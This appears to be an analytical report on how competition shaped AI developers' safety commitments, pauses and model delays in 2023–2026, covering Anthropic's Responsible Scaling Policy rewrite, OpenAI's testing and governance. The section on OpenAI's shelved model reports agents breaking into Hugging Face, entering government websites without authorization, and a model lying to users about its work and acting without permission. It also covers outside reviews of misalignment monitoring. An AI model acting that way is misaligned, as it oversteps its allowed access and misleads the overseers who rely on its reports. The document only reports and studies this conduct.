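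Suppliers are harder to resist because several of them are also investors. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes how much the two companies have at stake. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Even without voting rights, a supplier that lost confidence in Anthropic could refuse to expand a contract or give scarce new chips to another customer first.

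A short delay should not lead a supplier to cut off a developer's computing power, because the supplier gets paid whether or not the developer is training a new model. Long contracts also protect the developer, since a supplier cannot simply abandon them, and so does using several suppliers. Microsoft had so much influence in 2023 partly because OpenAI depended on it for nearly all its computing power, and OpenAI has since signed large contracts with other companies. A delay of a year or more is riskier because it could make suppliers doubt that the developer will be able to pay.

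None of these structures can stop researchers from resigning. If OpenAI's foundation fired a popular chief executive, employees could again force it to reverse the decision. They would find it much easier to accept a halt to one model, and some might welcome it, particularly if the committee explained its reasons. The 2023 board barely explained its decision, so its defeat doesn't show that employees would reject every safety decision.

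At a company with a controlling founder, the outcome depends on the founder's standing. Researchers who want to release a model can still leave for a competitor, but they cannot replace the founder. Researchers could also threaten to leave if the founder ignored a danger, and rivals would be eager to hire them. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk could offer very high pay to replace some unhappy employees, but probably not most of a research laboratory at once.

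Anthropic's staff would probably accept a delay that the founders and trustees both supported. If only the trustees wanted one, they would face the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees now own stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The trustees would do best to persuade at least one founder before trying to impose a delay. The other founders could not then dissolve the trust, and employees would be less likely to see the dispute as outsiders attacking the company.

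## Which safety commitments gave way?

AI developers have cut, hurried or rewritten several safety commitments since 2023. The evidence that competition was a cause is strongest for OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. In the other cases, the evidence comes mostly from unnamed employees, or the cause is unknown.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

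In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days.

Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never given it close to 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading safety work across its research groups instead of keeping a separate team. Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

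The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so in May 2024 it could have argued that most of the promised amount was still to come. It could no longer argue this once it had closed the team.

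Leike's complaint suggests that the team lost chips to commercial work. But competition with other companies may not have been the main cause, since nobody has published how OpenAI divided its chips, and Sutskever had lost influence after helping to remove Altman in 2023. If *Fortune*'s sources are right, directors who asked for a regular count of the team's chips would have seen the shortfall long before Leike resigned.

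### Testing against the clock

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google and gave safety staff nine days for their tests. Some worked 20-hour days. People involved told the newspaper that a later analysis found the model had exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and lead them into dangerous or illegal acts.

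*The Washington Post* reported that testing lasted one week, and one of its sources said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The year before, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models before release. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the *Post* that OpenAI had completed the tests but was rethinking how it did them.

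The sources were anonymous, but the launch date supports their account. OpenAI apparently decided how long the tests could take based on a competitor's schedule. A few more weeks of testing would have cost OpenAI much less than the long delays discussed earlier.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months, while some testers of the newer o3 had less than a week. Testers blamed competition. OpenAI credited automated tests and said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both explanations could be true. Automation saves time when testing for known dangers, but people still need time to look for new ones.

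OpenAI also rewrote its safety framework that month. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers to track under the framework and left it to other policies.

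The clause explicitly concerns competition, though adding it did not by itself weaken any safeguard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Each company could justify lower standards by pointing to the least careful one, even if none would have lowered its standards alone.

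### Late documents at Google and xAI

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a safety report for each important new model. In May 2024, Google, xAI and other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model, but the public was already using it. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made in Seoul, which Google denied.

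xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models, and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It took six. It also released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, which followed about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

These delays left customers and outside researchers relying on the companies' word during the weeks when a warning would have been most useful. Nobody has shown that competition caused the delays, and writing a report costs very little compared with building the model. A late report also does not prove that a company skipped any tests.

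### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-documented case. Anthropic (2023) based the first version on AI Safety Levels, modeled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A more capable model would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not provide them in time, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous.

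Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before it dropped the pause. In October 2024 it extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and widened an exception that had covered only extreme emergencies. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the list of insiders whom its next level of security, ASL-3, had to stop. It put ASL-3 into effect eight days later.

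The larger change came on February 24, 2026. The table compares three versions of the policy.

| Version | If the required safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses development or delays release | It may loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | It uses temporary measures that are just as protective, or withdraws the model. It pauses training of equally capable models until security is adequate | It might lower its safeguards, but would admit the overall danger and press the US government to act |
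| February 2026 | It publishes its view of the risk and explains why it is going ahead, with a duty to delay only in certain situations | The strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 average pace into one year.

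- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

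Neither situation is likely to arise often, because the first requires a large lead and the second requires every leading competitor to be careful and to prove it. The promise does not cover the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is reckless.

Anthropic withdrew the promise that might have stopped development but kept its ASL-3 safeguards, as it had already agreed to do. These safeguards include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had expected the security part to need 5% to 10% of its employees, which would be 265 to 530 people at its present size, but Anthropic (2026) describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

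The board was directly involved. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the directors approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The new version now requires the trust's approval as well as the board's if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. This could let the trustees block such a decision, but management writes the risk assessment, and the board can change the policy without the trust's consent.

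Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. A board that wants to pause is therefore as free to do so as before, but a director who wants a pause can no longer point to a public promise that requires one. In April, Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

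- Its danger thresholds were harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth.
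- The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organization RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable governments' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

The company also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor.

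Anthropic named competition as a cause more clearly than any other developer in these cases. But it also wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic was protecting its mission or its revenue. A company that believes safety depends on staying at the frontier will make the same choice as one that only wants to keep its customers. Redwood Research's "rushed reasonable developer", described earlier, faces this kind of pressure. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if a delay would help safety but hurt business, and under Anthropic's argument such cases are rare.

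### What the critics answered

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object that Anthropic gained from people's belief in it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements among developers and governments harder. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly before it had to break the old policy.

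Mowshowitz cites an earlier online exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise from the policy's second page. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks this belief gave people a reason to approve of working there.

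Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments to openness still matter somewhat. Habryka answered that a company cannot experiment with firm commitments, because a commitment it drops when circumstances change was never firm.

This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary promises, even from honest people. A promise to pause is useful to outsiders mainly because it should hold when pausing is expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise because of the expense, outsiders learn little more from it than what the company currently intends. Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

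Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic always focused too much on future catastrophes and neglected the harm its products could already do. She says it is now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

### Were the promises badly designed?

Some promises deserved revision, such as Anthropic's commitment to test its models every three months. The company found that this schedule made staff repeat tests often instead of improving them. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Testing every six months could well be safer if the tests are better.

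The case for dropping the pause is more mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, describe how the old policy could reward self-deception. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so it had a reason not to. They opposed the change at first, but came to think that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep.

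They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and point out that the exception about rivals had made the promise conditional for some time. They also value Anthropic's addition of a public list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months that covers some models it uses only internally. But Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports.

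Even if Anthropic's original promise was badly designed, its replacement didn't have to be so much weaker. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Either would have cost much less than a pause, and directors could have enforced it without knowing what rivals would do.

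The timing of the rewrite also raises doubts. On February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old policy's first threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the danger from models with harmful goals. The new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had already started publishing similar reports voluntarily, so it was not simply trying to avoid writing them, but the old rules were about to become more demanding.

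Poor design and competition are therefore parts of the same explanation. Anthropic made a promise that it could sustain against competitors only if other companies or governments followed, and they didn't. Williams and Freund fear that other developers could now cite the revision as a reason to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

A company that discloses changes to its safety commitments can look worse than one that doesn't. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company publishes no record of its changes. Anthropic publishes such a record, so critics can examine each change. A company with fewer documented reversals may simply have promised less or kept poorer records.

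### Staff who resigned

Safety staff can see decisions that outsiders cannot, so their reasons for leaving are useful evidence, though some leave for several reasons at once. In February 2026, shortly before Anthropic changed its policy, a departing safety researcher wrote that "the world is in peril". According to ArcaMax, he blamed a series of connected crises, not only AI.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He believed both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had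 also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Coxon's account supports the view that competition shapes priorities at both companies. But it is a judgment about their general direction, which is weaker evidence than a record of managers cutting a particular test short. Colleagues who disagreed with him had less reason to speak publicly, so resignations alone cannot show what most safety staff think.

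Employees' silence is not good evidence that they are satisfied either. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped this practice after journalists revealed it, and Altman apologized. Anthropic promises in its policy that no such agreement will stop employees from raising safety concerns.

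In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. This could make it harder for those companies to hire, but staff who leave give up the bargaining power described earlier.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on November 18, 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares. The organizers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its February decision to drop its commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to develop faster.

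Such a varied group probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about how much caution is right. The statement does show that dropping a promise can damage a company's reputation months later, but Anthropic still completed its share sale that week.

### What outside reviewers found

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting rules their competitors already have.

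The weakest areas included some that matter most when a safety measure is expensive. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies wrote, so their actual practices could be better or worse.

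Legal penalties may make frameworks vaguer, because they give a company's lawyers a reason to avoid precise promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is far less than the rough estimate of $4 billion for a six-week delay, so the fine alone would hardly persuade a board to keep an expensive promise.

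The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses a wider range of company conduct. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies received better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and its reviewers' grades involve judgment, but the results are broadly consistent with Stelling and colleagues' finding that even the leading companies fall well short.

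In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

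Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

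If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, each improvement removes some of the protection unless the safeguards improve too. This is worrying because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

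METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data and much more access than its previous assessment. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Williams and Freund had warned that a company would be reluctant to declare a threshold crossed if doing so could force it to pause. Anthropic no longer has that reason to be reluctant, but it still reached a more reassuring conclusion than METR did.

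## When have AI developers delayed or withheld models for safety?

AI developers have given up sales or time for safety several times since 2022. The delays lasted weeks or months, and the companies usually continued their research in the meantime. The latest delay was Anthropic's. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause, and nine months later it chose to delay its next training run.

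### Anthropic's first model, Mythos and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a working Claude model in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and it drew an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Claude reached the public only in March 2023, so Anthropic lost the chance to be first with this kind of product. Futurism calls Amodei's account of the decision "mythologizing". The choice was easier than it would be today, because Anthropic was then a small research company with few customers. It also didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI started one a few months later.

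In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and released Fable, the version with safeguards, about two months later. It has kept this arrangement for newer versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. The original restriction cost Anthropic roughly two months of sales to everyone else. Now that most customers can buy Fable, the continuing restriction probably costs much less.

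In early 2026, Anthropic also risked a government contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected these limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which discourages other defense contractors from using Claude. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional. The contract is worth about one day's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but the company was much smaller when it refused, and losing other contractors' business could cost it more than losing the contract.

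The refusal also brought in some customers. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* cites an Axios report that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the following days. But people who download an app to support a company in a public fight may not pay more for a safer model, and this fight was about how a customer could use Claude, not about delaying it.

### OpenAI's shelved model

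OpenAI delayed models in 2026 after visible failures. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, the company described a two-week pause in training and additional security controls, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Fortune*. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models. In September, OpenAI disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. It then paused training of its most advanced models, promising to resume only when confident it had more safeguards.

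On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but did worse in two areas. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

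OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers probably waited only a month or two longer for a better model. No public figure exists for the lost sales or for how much of the work on GPT-6.1 OpenAI could reuse.

This is good evidence that a company that needs investors' money will sometimes withhold a nearly finished product. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold this model back, because customers would have noticed its faults, and businesses do not want an agent that lies about its work or acts without permission. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when launching another unreliable agent would have been especially awkward.

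### What Anthropic announced in November 2026

By the autumn, many people in the industry were asking for a way to slow down together. In July, 1,386 employees of AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

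Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He announced four main measures:

- Training: Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.
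- Releases: the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as letting safety and security keep up with development.
- Staff: Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.
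- Internal use: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He says no security incident prompted the delay. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed failures that were already public.

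Anthropic may give up more through the staff transfer than through any other measure. Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four developers combined, so adding a hundred is a large change by the industry's standards, even if Anthropic defines safety work more broadly than she did. The transferred employees' wages might come to $200 million a year at $2 million each, but Anthropic would pay them anyway. The main loss is the work they would have done on more capable models. Unlike the training delay, the first group's transfer has no planned end.

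Anthropic's safety framework probably did not require the training delay. The February version requires a delay mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead or when every leading competitor is demonstrably careful, and Amodei's description of a close race fits neither case. The board had unanimously approved that version, according to a *TIME* report quoted by Slashdot, and a director quoted by Semafor defended its flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's decision to delay anyway answers some of the criticism it received for dropping the pause.

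Press coverage of the announcement does not mention a board vote. Outsiders cannot tell whether the directors made the decision, approved a proposal from Amodei or heard about it afterwards.

### What continued, and what could end

Anthropic did not stop developing AI. Smaller-scale research continued, and Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to its existing models. Amodei still thinks pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

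METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had the year before.

None of the measures is a permanent commitment. The training delay could end in January, and Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough to resume releasing models. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment. He describes the measures as first steps that he hopes to formalize over time, so for now the company can freely withdraw them.

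In the LessWrong discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing". He suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and could check how it used the time.

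Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice. The cases above fit Mowshowitz's description.

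### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on November 30 and closed up 15.9%. The price was moving too much in those weeks for one day's gain to show that investors reward caution.

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Nasdaq Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Sold at $83 before trading, opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | Down 2.3% |
| Following week | Fell as low as $73.85 | |
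| November 27 | Up 11.0%, to $91.88 | Up 2.3% |
| November 30 | Up 15.9%, to $106.45 | Up 1.45% |
| December 3 | Reached a record $123.18 during the day | |

The first day's prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

A share price reflects what investors expect a company's future profits to be worth, and news that changes their expectations usually moves the price within minutes. To measure the effect of an announcement, economists take the change in the share price and subtract the change they would have expected from the movement of the whole market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq rose 1.45% that day. Subtracting this from Anthropic's rise leaves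 about 14.4 percentage points that the market's movement doesn't explain.

Economists then ask how unusual such a rise is for that company. This normally takes months of price data, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days. On the sixth, the Friday before the essay, they had beaten the Nasdaq by almost 9 percentage points. They also rose 5.7% in the first 50 minutes of trading on December 2. *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) lists only one news item from the day before that rise, about a lawsuit against Nvidia.

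A realistic effect from the delay would have been too small to see among these price movements. The earlier rough estimate was that a six-week delay might lower Anthropic's value by about 1.1%, or about $1 a share. The price rose by $14.57 on November 30, and it could have risen that much for other reasons even if investors had subtracted the full dollar for the delay.

Several other explanations are plausible:

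- Rumors of a breakthrough: over the weekend, people in the industry had been saying that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed this and that some experts thought the claims were overblown. Investors who believed even part of the story might have valued Anthropic's models more highly.
- A recovery that had already begun: the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) describes a strong rise before Amodei published anything.
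- Old news: Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was probably the same delay. If so, careful investors had included it in the price before November 30.
- A rival that was also waiting: a few hours after the essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Deutscher reports that they described a similar step with OpenAI's own next flagship model. A delay costs Anthropic less if its closest competitor is delaying too.
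- Good news in the delay itself: investors may have thought that Anthropic could afford to wait because its models were well ahead. They may also have hoped that extra care would prevent another government order like the one in June, which took its best models off the market for twenty days.

The timing does not distinguish between these explanations. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on the essay about twenty minutes before trading opened, so the 7% rise at the opening reflected both the essay and everything investors had heard over the weekend. More than half of the day's rise came later, after investors had had time to react to the delay.

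The rumors probably mattered more than the delay, because cryptography was still affecting the shares days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) links the record price on December 3 to investors' interest in new encryption methods and to a statement by US agencies that recent AI advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

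The price is evidence against the fear that investors would severely punish any delay. If they had expected a six-week delay to destroy a fifth of the company's value, only extraordinarily good news could have hidden the fall. A board can reasonably infer that shareholders will tolerate a short delay by a fast-growing company, but not that they will pay for one.

### How much time the delay buys

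The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. They can run experiments on existing models and find better training methods, so by January they may be able to start a better run than the one they postponed.

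The 14-day wait may slow progress more, because it applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, Lifland's group expects that full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Researchers would lose fairly little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

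These estimates depend on one group's model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland says the uncertainty about waiting periods is high. Even an effect several times larger would be short compared with what the critics want. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

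The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

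RogerDearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, defends Anthropic by pointing to the rest of the package, especially the researchers who moved to safety work. He also argues that stopping alone could be a mistake for a company that believes it is safer than its rivals. Letting the others take over makes a good outcome less likely if, in his illustrative figures, things would go well 80% of the time under Anthropic and 60% under anyone else. This is a coherent reason for a limited delay, but it depends on Anthropic judging its own safety correctly, and every developer has an incentive to think it is the careful one.

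The 2 to 3 days also measure only part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. Better security could prevent a thief from getting the next model at all, which would be very valuable even if the model arrived on the original date. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mostly on how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment by January, and nobody outside the company can judge that yet.

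If the AI Futures Project is right, the delay should also cost less than it first appears. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived two and a half days late instead of six weeks late, the earlier method would put the loss at about 0.07% of its value, or roughly $1 billion instead of $15 billion. The true cost could well lie between these figures, since Anthropic may catch up on research quickly but still release a new product some weeks late. A board can easily approve a measure that slows the company very little, but such a measure disappoints people who want AI development to slow down.

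### Would an ordinary board have agreed?

No leading AI developer has an ordinary board, so there is no direct test of whether such a board would pay for slower, safer design. One hypothetical case is a company with Anthropic's technology but one vote per share, little money in reserve, and directors whom investors could replace each year.

Its directors could still have found good business reasons for a six-week delay. Stolen weights would help competitors as well as criminals, and a poorly aligned model would annoy customers. Directors could legally accept these reasons. Anthropic also raised a record sum from investors after warning them in its prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. The shares carried little voting power, but investors could have refused to buy them.

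OpenAI is the closest real comparison for financial pressure because it still depends on private investors. They could not have voted out its directors, but they could have withheld new funding. That risk evidently did not stop OpenAI from delaying models for a few weeks or months.

A shortage of cash would make the decision harder. If the imaginary company were losing $2 billion a month and had $9 billion left, a six-week delay would leave it with $3 billion less when it launched its next model. It might have to raise money before it had the model to show investors. Anthropic's large reserves let it decide without this worry.

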